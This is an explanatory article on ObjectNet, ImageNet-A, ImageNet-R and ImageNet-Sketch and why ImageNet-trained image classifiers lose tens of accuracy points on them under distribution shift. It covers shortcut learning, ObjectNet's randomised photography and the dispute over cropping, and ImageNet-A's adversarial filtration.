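# ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch: test sets on which "superhuman" image classifiers failed

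## ImageNet accuracy, superhuman claims and distribution shift

ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are four sets of images for testing image classifiers, the programs that name the object in a picture. Research groups in the United States released them in 2019 and 2020. Each contains objects from the classes of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that researchers used to train and rank most classifiers of the 2010s. The new sets show these objects in ways that ImageNet seldom does, such as a chair lying on its side in a washroom, a dragonfly that an earlier classifier had failed to name, or a lighthouse drawn as a cartoon. People can still name most of the objects, but classifiers that had done about as well as a person on ImageNet, or better, lost tens of percentage points of accuracy on the new sets.

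### The ImageNet task

ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Most research uses a much smaller subset, which the organisers of an annual competition selected and kept fixed from 2012. It has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training photographs, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. An ImageNet-trained classifier is a neural network that has learned from the training photographs to choose among the 1,000 classes. Because the organisers kept the test labels secret, researchers mostly report accuracy on the validation images, which many of them, including the makers of ObjectNet, call the ImageNet test set.

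The organisers found pictures by typing class names into image search engines, in English and several other languages. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote on whether each picture showed the class. The classes vary widely in how specific they are, from "strawberry" and "mosque" to each of 120 breeds of dog.

For each image, a classifier ranks the classes from most to least likely. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose official label is the classifier's first guess, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose label is among its first five. The competition used top-5 accuracy because each image has only one official label, however many objects are in it. A street scene labelled "horse cart" may also contain a minibus, and a classifier that ranks "minibus" first and "horse cart" second is wrong by top-1 and right by top-5. Error is 100%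 minus accuracy. Random guessing among 1,000 equally common classes would give 0.1% top-1 accuracy and 0.5% top-5 accuracy.

### The superhuman claims of 2015

The winning top-5 error in the ImageNet competition fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014. In February 2015, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reported 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, to their knowledge the first result better than the human figure of 5.1%. (*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) instead credits ResNet, a later network by the same four people, which won that year's competition with 3.57%.) He and colleagues warned that their result did not make machine vision better than human vision in general, but some writers later called ImageNet classifiers "superhuman".

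The human error rate of 5.1% comes from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. A second person, who had practised on 100, mislabelled 12.0% of 258 images. With a sample of 1,500, the 5.1% is uncertain by about one percentage point either way, so 4.94% was a tie, while ResNet's 3.57% was clearly better than that one annotator. These are top-5 error rates, which are a lenient measure. The best single network of He and colleagues had a top-5 error of 5.71% but a top-1 error of 21.59%. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with five trained labellers and several permitted labels per image, and found that only models from 2020 were on a par with the best of the five.

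A person and a network with similar error totals can also make different mistakes. Russakovsky and colleagues examined the errors that their main annotator and GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, made on the same 1,500 images. About 37% of the person's errors were confusions between fine-grained classes such as dog breeds, and another 24% came from not knowing that the right class was on the list. Only 7% of GoogLeNet's errors were fine-grained. Its other errors included small or thin objects (21%), photographs with colour filters (13%), and paintings, sketches, plush toys and statues (6%), where the person made no errors. ImageNet has few pictures of this last kind, so they added little to GoogLeNet's total. A network that can tell terriers apart but can't recognise a scorpion therefore does better on this test than a person with the opposite strengths.

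Top-1 accuracy on the validation images has since reached about 90%, high enough for label quality to matter. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025), in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, cite estimates that around 20% of ImageNet labels have some problem; in the class "polecat", only 32% of the images are labelled correctly. A lead of a point or two between strong classifiers therefore means little, but a loss of forty points is still meaningful.

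### What a distribution shift is

Write x for an image and y for its label. Any collection of pictures has a distribution p(x), which tells how often each kind of picture turns up: in ImageNet, upright chairs are common and overturned chairs rare. There is also p(y|x), the probability of each label given the picture, which for a clear picture of one object is close to certainty. A distribution shift, in the sense that matters here, is a change in p(x) without a change in p(y|x):

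p_train(x) ≠ p_test(x), while p_train(y|x) = p_test(y|x).

Statisticians call this covariate shift, and *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) credits the idea to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. The second half of the definition makes the test fair. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) points out that sea turtles mostly appear in photographs of the sea and tortoises in photographs of land, but a tortoise photographed in the sea is still a tortoise. The definition excludes tests with classes absent from training, which *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) treats separately as semantic shift. A classifier with a fixed list of 1,000 answers could not identify those classes correctly.

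Accuracy can fall even when the right answers have not changed, because it is an average over p(x), the distribution of inputs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier is right on 95% of upright chairs and 40% of overturned ones. If 98% of the test photographs show upright chairs, its accuracy is 93.9%. If half of them do, its accuracy is 67.5%, which would be almost impossible to predict from the first figure alone.

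The classic statistical remedy is to weight each training image by p_test(x)/p_train(x), so that kinds of picture more common in the test set than in the training set count for more. This works only if the training set contains some of them. ImageNet's annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020, *The Many Faces of Robustness*), and weighting cannot add drawings to a set that left them out. The instruction also conflicts slightly with the definition's assumption that labels stay the same, because a drawing of a lighthouse belongs under "lighthouse" in the ordinary understanding but not under ImageNet's own rules.

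### Natural shifts and computer-made ones

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift natural if the test set consists of unmodified images, and synthetic if someone has altered existing images to test robustness. All four test sets are natural in this sense. A painting of a dog counts as unmodified because nobody made it by running a program on an ImageNet photograph.

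The best-known synthetic test is ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, simulated weather and compression damage to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity. Researchers therefore know exactly what changed and can compare each altered image with the original. They have neither advantage with natural shifts, because new photographs have no clean originals and may differ from the old ones in lighting, camera, clutter and viewpoint all at once.

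Adversarial perturbations are a more targeted kind of synthetic change. An algorithm searches for a tiny alteration to a particular image that will make a particular classifier fail. In the strictest version that Taori and colleagues used, no colour value could change by more than half a step on a scale of 255. A looser version allowed two steps, which a person would hardly notice. These perturbations are easy to confuse with ImageNet-A, because Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced that set in a paper titled *Natural Adversarial Examples*. ImageNet-A consists of ordinary, unaltered photographs, chosen because a classifier already got them wrong.

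Across 204 ImageNet models, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best, so a classifier that is accurate on images with computer-generated fog may still misclassify an overturned chair. However, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues found that training on artificially distorted images did improve accuracy on paintings, toys and similar depictions of objects.

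### Shortcuts

Part of the reason is that classifiers can get the right label from the wrong cues. In the standard example, from Beery, Van Horn and Perona's *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), a recognition system labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but not "cow", and in another beach scene the closest label it gave was "mammal". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that if most cows in the training images stand on grass, a classifier can do well at finding cows by detecting grass. A shortcut is a cue like this, which predicts the label in the training images but does not define the object.

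An ordinary test set is poor at exposing shortcuts. ImageNet's validation and test images came from the same sort of web search as its training images, so cows stand on grass in all of them, and a network that recognises pasture scores nearly as well as one that recognises cows. Russakovsky and colleagues had indirect evidence of this in 2014. On very large things, such as boathouses and steel arch bridges, the best competition entries classified objects with 96.4% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 73.4% when they also had to draw a box around the object. For the next size down, which included killer whales and schooners, the figures were 97.0% and 82.4%. Their explanation was that very large objects tend to have distinctive surroundings, which help a classifier name the object but not find it. That help disappears when the surroundings change. Shortcuts therefore make a classifier vulnerable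 to distribution shift, since a shift in p(x) does most harm where it breaks a cue the classifier relied on.

### Percentage points and proportions

Reports of the resulting losses are easy to misread. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues write that the network DenseNet-121 has an accuracy of about 2% on ImageNet-A, "an accuracy drop of approximately 90%". They mean percentage points. A classifier that falls from 92% to 2% loses 90 percentage points, which is about 98% of its original accuracy. If it had lost only 90% of its original accuracy, it would still be right on 9.2% of the images, more than four times as many as it is at 2%.

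Papers commonly report changes in accuracy or error in percentage points or as relative percentages, and sometimes give both. Kaiming He and colleagues describe their improvement on the 2014 winner, from 6.66% error to 4.94%, as 1.7% and also as a 26% relative improvement. Taori and colleagues call a fall in accuracy from 0.80 to 0.75 a 5% drop, meaning 5 points; the relative loss is 6.25%. Points are the better unit for comparing a classifier's accuracy on two test sets, as long as the starting accuracy is also reported, because a classifier that starts at 60% can lose at most 60 points.

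A drop in points must also be measured from the model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images of the same classes as the new test set. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, has a top-1 accuracy of about 76% on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. On ordinary photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-R, with its answers limited to those 200, its accuracy is 92.1%, largely because the choice is easier and most of the near-identical dog breeds are gone. Measuring the ImageNet-R drop from the 1,000-class score would therefore understate it by about 16 points.

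### The four test sets

The number of classes shared with ImageNet varies widely among the four sets. ObjectNet (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) has 313 classes of household object, but only 113 of them are also in ImageNet. Wang and colleagues kept all 1,000 ImageNet classes for ImageNet-Sketch. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each use 200, chosen so that a wrong answer would be a gross mistake rather than a confusion of similar classes such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers.

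| Test set | Year | Images | Classes shared with ImageNet | Source | How the makers chose the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 2019 | 50,000 | 113 (of 313) | New photographs by crowd workers in their own homes | Random instructions set the room, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint |
| ImageNet-A | 2019 | 7,500 | 200 | iNaturalist, Flickr, DuckDuckGo | Kept clear photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong |
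| ImageNet-R | 2020 | 30,000 | 200 | Mainly Flickr, plus drawings from ImageNet-Sketch | Searched for art, cartoons, toys, tattoos and other renditions, then checked them by hand |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 2019 | 50,000 | 1,000 | Google Images | Searched in black and white for "sketch of" and the class name, then removed wrong results by hand |

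## ObjectNet: photographs with pose, viewpoint and background set at random

A shortcut works only as long as the cue and the label occur together. To break that link, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab had a computer pick the room, pose and camera angle of each ObjectNet photograph at random.

### What a control does

In an experiment, a control removes a way of getting the right result for the wrong reason. A drug trial, for example, assigns patients to the drug or the placebo at random so that the healthier ones don't all end up in one group. Barbu and colleagues argue that computer vision had relied on the size of its datasets instead of on controls. Size does not help if all the pictures come from the same kind of source. Large image collections draw heavily on sites such as Flickr, where people post photographs they want others to see,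 and few of those photographs show an object in an unusual position, such as a chair lying on its side.

The effect of randomising can be written down. Let y be the label and b the background. By Bayes' rule,

p(y|b) = p(y) × p(b|y) / p(b).

Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of web photographs of frying pans show kitchens, and that 25% of all the photographs do. A classifier that recognises only the kitchen can then rate "frying pan" 0.9/0.25 = 3.6 times as likely as before. If a computer assigns the rooms at random, p(b|y) equals p(b), so the ratio is 1 and recognising the kitchen doesn't help to predict the label. The same holds for pose and viewpoint.

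Besides removing a helpful cue, randomising produces kinds of picture that the training photographs hardly contain. A classifier that had never used the background could still fail on a chair seen from underneath because it had seen so few chairs from that angle. One cannot tell from a low score on ObjectNet which of the two effects caused it.

### How workers took the photographs

The makers began with a list of 420 common household objects. They dropped 55 that were hard for workers to move (beds), unsafe to handle (fire alarms), alive (plants), a risk to privacy, or too confusing (people disagreed about what an armband is). They dropped another 52, such as golf clubs, for being too rare, which left 313 classes.

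A worker on Mechanical Turk first saw ten object names and either chose an object they had at home or asked for ten more names. The system offered less common objects more often, to keep the classes about equal in size. The worker then switched to a phone, which showed a description of the object in one to four words but no example picture, because workers might have looked for an object like the one pictured. The only exceptions were forks and spoons, which came with rough sketches because people could not agree on how to name their sides.

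Each photograph had a randomly chosen room, viewpoint and rotation. The room was a kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom, and the camera pointed at the object from the top, from the side or at 45 degrees. The 50 possible rotations were spread evenly over a sphere, with those near the equator and the poles moved exactly onto them. The worker's phone showed a rectangular prism with named faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turning from the object's usual pose to the required one. The prism then stayed on the screen over the camera's picture, and the worker lined the object up with it, holding or propping up the object if necessary. The task took about a minute and a half, at an average wage of 10 dollars an hour, so each photograph cost about 25 cents in wages.

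5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs. The makers checked every image by hand and discarded about 48%, which left 50,000. In 23% of cases the worker had photographed a picture of the object on a screen. Another 20% came from centralised workplaces, where many workers would have photographed their objects against the same backgrounds. About 10% showed the wrong room, a face or private information, and some images had more than one of these faults. The checkers had instructions to reject only clear violations, so that they would not discard pictures just for being hard to recognise.

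Four rooms, three viewpoints and 50 rotations make 600 combinations, but ObjectNet has only about 160 photographs per class on average. It therefore covers at most about a quarter of the combinations for a typical class. ObjectNet is good for measuring average accuracy over random conditions, but much less useful for showing how a particular condition affects recognition of a particular object.

### A test set with no training set

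Training and test sets from the same source, like ImageNet's, share biases, including some that people cannot see but a large network can use. Barbu and colleagues therefore released ObjectNet as a test set only. Its licence also forbids using the images to adjust any model's parameters.

Images can end up in training data by accident despite a licence. A popular dataset of bird photographs had already turned out to overlap with ImageNet, which cast doubt on some published results. Each ObjectNet image therefore has a red border one pixel wide, which users must remove just before testing. The border identifies an image as test material if it turns up in a training set, and a reverse image search can show where copies have gone.

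### The drop of 40 to 45 points

Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet-trained classifiers that were among the best of their time: AlexNet (2012), VGG-19 (2014), ResNet-152 (2016), Inception-v4 (2017), NASNet-A and PNASNet-5L (both 2018). On the 113 classes that the two datasets share, both top-1 and top-5 accuracy were 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

Over six years of progress on ImageNet, newer networks did better than older ones on both ImageNet and ObjectNet, but the gap between the two scores stayed about the same. ResNet-152 got 29% of ObjectNet images right overall. It recognized 60 to 80% of plungers, safety pins and drills, but fewer than 5% of French presses, pitchers and plates.

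### Room, rotation and viewpoint

Each photograph comes with a record of its room, rotation and viewpoint, so the makers could compare ResNet-152's accuracy under different conditions. Accuracy differed between the best and worst conditions by about 15 percentage points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. The makers concluded that ObjectNet's controls for these three factors explain the poor performance.

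To get these figures, ObjectNet's makers ranked the conditions separately for each class, from highest accuracy to lowest, and then averaged over the classes at each rank. The figures therefore do not mean that kitchens are 15 points easier than bedrooms. A plain average over classes would hide the effect of the room, because frying pans may be easiest to recognize in the kitchen and pillows in the bedroom, and these differences would cancel out.

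But ranking also produces gaps by chance. Suppose the room made no difference. A class with 160 photographs has about 40 in each room, and if the classifier's true accuracy is 29%, the score for each room has a standard error of √(0.29 × 0.71 / 40), or about 7 points. Among four such scores, the highest will on average exceed the lowest by about two standard errors, or roughly 15 points. For a class with a true accuracy of 10%, the gap from chance alone would be about 10 points. Chance could therefore account for most of the published background figure. With three viewpoints and about 53 photographs for each, chance would produce a gap of 7 to 11 points, so the viewpoint figure is more likely to contain a real effect. Rotation is the hardest to judge because a class has about three photographs for each of the 50 rotations, so its accuracy for one rotation will nearly always be 0, 33, 67 or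 100%. Barbu and colleagues warn that some parts of their rotation graph rest on few images. Ranking the conditions on half of the photographs and measuring the gaps on the other half would have avoided the problem.

Barbu and colleagues also write that accuracy mostly returns to ImageNet levels if one keeps only the better conditions. The three gaps are not enough to support this. Each gap is between the worst condition and the best, while the drop of 40 to 45 points is measured at the average over all conditions. If the conditions were evenly spaced, moving from the average to the best would gain half of each gap, or 25 points in total if the gains added up. That would be a large part of the drop but clearly not all of it, and some of the 25 points would be due to luck.

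### Retraining on ObjectNet

Classifiers may instead have done worse because ObjectNet's images look different, having been taken with phone cameras in dim indoor light. If so, a few examples should be enough for a classifier to adjust. ObjectNet's makers tested this by making a one-time exception to their rule against training on the dataset. They took a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer, which turns the network's internal description of an image into a choice of class.

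| ObjectNet images per class used in retraining | Top-1 accuracy, 113 shared classes | Top-1 accuracy, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | not applicable |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

Barbu and colleagues cite a survey of 11 other datasets, on which retraining with eight images per class raised accuracy by about 37 points on average. On the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, it raised accuracy by 10 points. The comparison is a little unfair, because ResNet-152 had already been trained on those classes and had less to gain from its first few ObjectNet images. On all 313 classes, a more telling test, the network still got more than two thirds of the test images wrong after retraining with 64 images per class.

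So the difficulty is more than a superficial difference in style that a few examples can fix. The experiment is less informative about what a network could learn if all of its layers changed, because retraining the last layer can only recombine features that the network already has. If training on ImageNet didn't produce features for the underside of a kettle, 64 photographs of kettles won't add them. Even so, retraining recovered 21 points on the shared classes, about half of the original drop.

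### Finding an object and naming it

The main objection to these results came from Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*. Barbu and colleagues call their classifiers "object detectors", but a classifier gives one label to a whole picture, while a detector finds each object, draws a box around it and names it. ImageNet photographs mostly show one object, often close up, while ObjectNet photographs frequently include other things. A classifier that answers "table" for a mug on a table makes the same mistake as one that names the minibus next to the horse cart. Borji argues that part of the drop comes from this confusion between finding an object and naming it. Top-5 accuracy only partly corrects for this, since all five guesses can be other objects in the scene.

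To measure the effect, Borji drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 photographs of the 113 shared classes, then gave six ImageNet-trained networks only the contents of the box. The networks' average accuracy on bananas rose from 26.9% with the whole photograph to 70.3% with the box. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021), an extended version of the same work, reports that using the boxes raised overall accuracy by 10 to 15 points over the whole-image scores that Barbu and colleagues had published, and by 20 to 30 points over Borji's own whole-image scores.

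The two figures differ because the original code was not available, and Borji's networks scored lower on whole images than the published ones. He suspects that Barbu and colleagues had used test-time augmentation, which means running a classifier on several altered copies of an image and combining the answers. The gain of 20 to 30 points reflects only the change in cropping, but it is measured from Borji's unusually low scores. The gain of 10 to 15 points is measured from the published scores, so it compares results from two different procedures.

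Taking 10 to 15 points off the original drop leaves a drop of 25 to 35 points. In his most generous estimate, Borji added 30 points to the best published results and still found a gap of at least 15 points between ObjectNet and ImageNet. He therefore agreed with Barbu and colleagues that the networks do badly on ObjectNet, but thought the drop was smaller than they had reported.

Later work suggests that the gain from cropping is usually smaller. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), a study of networks trained on datasets of different sizes, also tested its models on Borji's boxes. For its largest ImageNet-trained network, cropping raised top-1 accuracy only from 36.0% to 41.6% and top-5 accuracy from 57.0% to 64.4%. The smaller ImageNet-trained networks gained four to six points in top-1 accuracy, and the largest version trained on about 300 million images gained five. Cropping may have helped these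 networks less because they received the middle of each photograph at 480 by 480 pixels, a little over twice the usual width and height, which already made small objects easier to make out. If a gain of about five points is typical for a good procedure, difficulty finding the object explains only a small part of the 40-to-45-point drop.

Besides locating the object for the classifier, cropping makes the object larger and removes other objects and most of the background, which ObjectNet randomises as a control. When a classifier recognises a banana in the cropped image but not in the full photograph of a washroom, the cause may be a competing object, a misleading background or the banana's small size. Borji's experiment cannot separate these causes.

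Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, examined size and position more closely. They made 324 versions of each image, at 36 scales and nine positions, and counted a network as right if even one version produced the correct label. ResNet-50 went from 36.2% to 76.8% on ObjectNet, and the best ImageNet-trained network reached 79.3%. The test is very lenient, since 324 different guesses would be enough to name all 113 classes, yet the best network never produced the correct label for about a fifth of the images. When the ImageNet-trained networks had to combine their answers from the enlarged versions, with no indication of which was right, their accuracy changed by about three points at most, and ResNet-50's fell. A good crop can therefore help a great deal, as Borji says, but these networks could not select it on their own.

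Choosing where to crop should not be very hard, because ObjectNet's objects are mostly in the middle of the picture. Crops from the centre did up to about 23 points better than crops from the worst position. Taesiri and colleagues also used a detector to count the objects in each picture. They found more in ObjectNet than in ImageNet images of the same classes, as Borji had supposed. The difference was only just statistically significant in a comparison of thousands of images, so it is probably small. Barbu and colleagues had described many of ObjectNet's backgrounds as "not particularly cluttered", which seems fair.

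Borji had proposed testing real object detectors. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) did this with EfficientDet, a detector trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with boxes around the objects. Although EfficientDet is built to find objects, its average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards both finding and naming them, fell by more than half, from 51.2 on COCO to 23.9 on ObjectNet. The two scores cover different mixes of objects, so they are only roughly comparable.

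Another reply is that finding an object is part of recognising it. A household robot would not see the kitchen with a box already drawn around the kettle, and people recognised objects in the same scenes with about 95% accuracy in a small pilot study by Barbu and colleagues. The whole-image test is therefore a reasonable measure of how useful a classifier would be in a home. Borji's boxes are better for testing how well a network has learned the shape of a kettle, which the whole-image test does not measure well.

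While drawing the boxes, Borji also noticed wrong labels, among them a "pillow", a "skirt" and a "tray", and many objects that he found hard to identify. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, estimated the number of wrong labels from the images on which two strong recent models agreed. On ImageNet, the shared answer was wrong in 5.3% of such cases, judged by carefully corrected labels. On ObjectNet, it differed from the official label in 9.0% of 11,916 cases. Volkov and colleagues attribute the excess to bad labels, which gives at least 436 wrong labels among the 18,574 images, or 2.3%. The estimate assumes that the two models are as reliable on ObjectNet as on ImageNet. If strange poses mislead both models in the same way, some of the 436 labels are right. Even several times as many wrong labels would explain only a fraction of the drop.

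### How much pose does by itself

Computer graphics can isolate the effect of pose, which photographs from people's homes cannot. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, used detailed 3D models of 17 objects from ImageNet classes, including a fire engine, a park bench and a shopping cart. They rotated each model in two-degree steps around each of three axes and placed it on three backgrounds, two of them ordinary scenes that suited the object and the third plain grey. Of the resulting 27,540 images, the 1,683 within 10 degrees of the upright pose served as the comparison. Every image had one large object in the centre and no other ImageNet object, so classifiers did not have to search for it.

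Abbas and Deny tested 38 networks. Accuracy was on average 29.5 points lower in the unusual poses than in the upright ones, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 points. Accuracy was lowest when the object was rotated by 90 degrees. Networks trained only on ImageNet did poorly as a group, and a network trained on 300 million images had the smallest drop. Even that network mistook a cannon at 90 degrees for a harp, and a tank for a shield. In a later test, *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people with unlimited time clearly outperformed networks on such images, so the pictures usually contain enough information to name the object.

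Pose alone can therefore produce a drop nearly as large as ObjectNet's, though this does not prove that it did so in ObjectNet. Abbas and Deny had picked objects that ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when upright, so accuracy had plenty of room to fall. Their objects, such as fire engines, also have a definite right way up, whereas ObjectNet has many objects, such as pens and safety pins, that look ordinary in almost any position. The effect of pose in ObjectNet is probably smaller than 30 points on average, and much larger for chairs than for pens.

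In the same experiments, Abbas and Deny compared pictures in which only the object had turned with pictures in which the whole scene had turned. Most of the weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright and lost accuracy when only the background turned, so they were relying partly on the background to identify the object. The best networks did better when object and scene turned together, and better still on unusual poses when Abbas and Deny removed the natural backgrounds. The weaker networks, which are closer to those that Barbu and colleagues tested, would therefore lose some useful information when an object appeared in an unfamiliar room.

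ObjectNet changes several things at once, and Abbas and Deny tried this as well. Turning an object around all three axes together cost another 6 to 16.5 points compared with turning it around one. When they also made the object smaller, the total drop ranged from 24.5 to 78.2 points. A simple rule predicted most of these results:

p(correct when turned and small) = p(correct when turned) × p(correct when small).

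Under this rule, a network that is right 70% of the time on turned objects and 70% of the time on small ones will be right about 49% of the time on objects that are both turned and small. Moderate difficulties can therefore combine into a severe one. This is another reason not to add up the gaps for background, rotation and viewpoint as if they were independent shares of one total.

The networks' accuracy fell less on real objects. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 frames from videos that people had filmed while walking around common objects. On average, the networks were only 5.2 points less accurate on these frames than on ImageNetV2, a newer set of ordinary photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet. Someone who walks around a bicycle films it from many sides, but the bicycle stays upright, so unusual camera positions may matter less than overturned objects. The people filming may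 also have avoided the strangest angles.

### What the workers could not randomise

ObjectNet's rotations are only approximately random. Workers could place an object to within about 20 degrees of the target, and some objects are much harder to balance on a corner than others, so the poses in the photographs still depend partly on the class. Workers turned soft objects such as shirts as instructed, but nothing controlled how they folded. The instructions named a room without saying where in the room to put the object or how tidy the place should be. Some cues to the label also remain, because certain objects are more likely to be in somebody's hand and some classes tend to have particular colours.

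ObjectNet is also limited to indoor objects that a person can pick up or push, and excludes anything very large, very small, dangerous or fixed to a wall. It has no animals, which make up a large part of ImageNet. The drop of 40 to 45 points was therefore measured only on 113 kinds of household object, and it could be larger or smaller for birds or buildings in unusual settings.

ObjectNet also lacks a second set of photographs, taken by the same workers with the same phones, showing the same objects upright and in their usual places. Such a set would settle most of the disputes about ObjectNet. ObjectNet's photographs differ from ImageNet's in room, rotation and viewpoint, but also in the cameras, the lighting and the objects themselves, which are whatever people happened to own rather than what they chose to show online. The difference in accuracy between the two ObjectNet sets would measure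 the effect of room, rotation and viewpoint, and the difference between the second set and ImageNet would measure the effect of everything else.

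## ImageNet-A: photographs kept because a classifier failed on them

For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded a large number of ordinary photographs, ran classifiers on them, and kept some of those on which the classifiers failed. ObjectNet's rooms and poses, by contrast, were chosen without looking at what any classifier got wrong.

Adversarial filtration keeps only the images that a chosen model gets wrong, in order to remove shortcuts. If a hummingbird feeder is enough for a classifier to predict "hummingbird", the classifier will be right about most photographs of hummingbirds at feeders, and the filter will discard those photographs. Filtering also removes photographs with helpful cues that nobody has thought of, whereas ObjectNet randomises only cues chosen in advance. However, the contents of the filtered test set depend on the classifier used for filtering.

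Researchers had already filtered language datasets in a similar way, though they removed only the easiest examples, while ImageNet-A keeps only the hardest. They found that examples that fooled one language model, BERT, did not reliably fool the weaker GPT-1, so photographs that fooled one image classifier might well not have fooled another.

### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

The makers first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They avoided lookalikes such as the two terriers, rare classes ("snow leopard"), things that had changed a lot since 2012 ("iPod"), vague classes ("spiral"), common backdrops ("valley") and groups that tend to overlap, such as "eraser", "pencil sharpener" and "pencil case". They then downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, a website where users post and identify pictures of wildlife, and from Flickr, DuckDuckGo and other sites, relying on users' labels and tags.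 ImageNet's test images alone would not have been enough, because some classes would have had none left after the first round of filtering.

The makers filtered the photographs with two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. One was trained further on the 200 classes only. The other kept its 1,000 possible answers, and the makers ignored the 800 that did not apply. Each network classified ten crops of every photograph, consisting of five patches and their mirror images. The makers discarded a photograph if any crop led to the right answer. They also discarded it if either network gave the true class a probability above 15%, which removed near misses.

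Some mistakes, such as confusing Persian cats and lynxes, were far more common than others. To keep the set varied, the makers allowed each kind of confusion at most 15 times. Graduate students then spent several months checking the remaining photographs by hand. They had memorised the classes so that they would notice if a photograph showed more than one. Basart (2021), one of the makers, explains in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* that a suitable photograph had to show a single, recognisable instance of its class. The finished set has 7,500 photographs, an average of 37 to 38 per class.

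Hendrycks and colleagues give the numbers for one class, dragonflies:

| Stage | Photographs left | Share of the downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 | 100% |
| After the two ResNet-50s | 8,925 | 11% |
| After the cap of 15 per confusion | 1,452 | 1.8% |
| After selection by hand | 80 | 0.1% |

The shortlist of 1,452 photographs was already very varied. It included at most 15 per confusion, so the networks must have mistaken dragonflies for at least 97 different things. The last step is weaker evidence of how common such photographs are, because the students stopped at 80 for lack of time and could have picked hundreds more.

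### Accuracy of about 2%

DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, classifies 2.16% of the photographs correctly. Standard classifiers usually reach 90% or more on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-18 all score between 1% and 2.2% on ImageNet-A, where random guessing would give 0.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, and it scored 2.17%, so the failures are not specific to the training runs that produced the filter.

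The paper "Natural Adversarial Examples" uses the Fréchet Inception Distance to check that the photographs come from a different distribution than ImageNet's. This measure compares two sets of images by the statistics of features that a neural network extracts from them. The distance is about 50 between ImageNet-A and ImageNet's validation images, and about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test images. Because the features come from a network, and networks were also used to select the photographs, the distance is a poor guide to how different the two sets would look to a person.

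Hendrycks and colleagues then tried to raise the score in several ways.

| Network | Change | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial training | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Textures from paintings | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | AugMix | 3.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Cutout | 4.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Mixup | 6.6% |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50 | About ten times more labelled photographs | 11.4% |
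| ResNet-152 | More layers | 6.1% |
| Res2Net-50 | Redesigned layers | 14.6% |
| Res2Net-152 | Redesigned layers, and more of them | 22.4% |
| DeiT-small | Vision transformer | 19.1% |
| DeiT-base | Larger vision transformer | 28.2% |

Most of the changes to ResNet-50 are forms of data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images. Cutout hides part of each image, Mixup blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another, and AugMix combines several alterations of the same image. Adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to tiny computer-made perturbations, lowered accuracy slightly. Replacing the textures of training images with those of paintings helps greatly against computer-generated noise and blur, but here it raised accuracy by only 0.13 points.

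More labelled data helped somewhat more. A ResNet-50 first trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images in some 21,000 classes, reached 11.41%. First training on Places365, a large collection of labelled scenes, did not help (1.56%). Training on ImageNet-A itself did not help either. A ResNet-50 retrained on 80% of the set, about 30 photographs per class, still named fewer than 2% of the remaining photographs correctly. On ObjectNet, retraining just the last layer with 16 photographs per class had recovered 16 points. A network can adjust to what ObjectNet's photographs share, such as phone cameras and household rooms. The photographs in ImageNet-A may have little in common except that ResNet-50 gets them wrong, especially since the makers limited how often any one mistake could appear.

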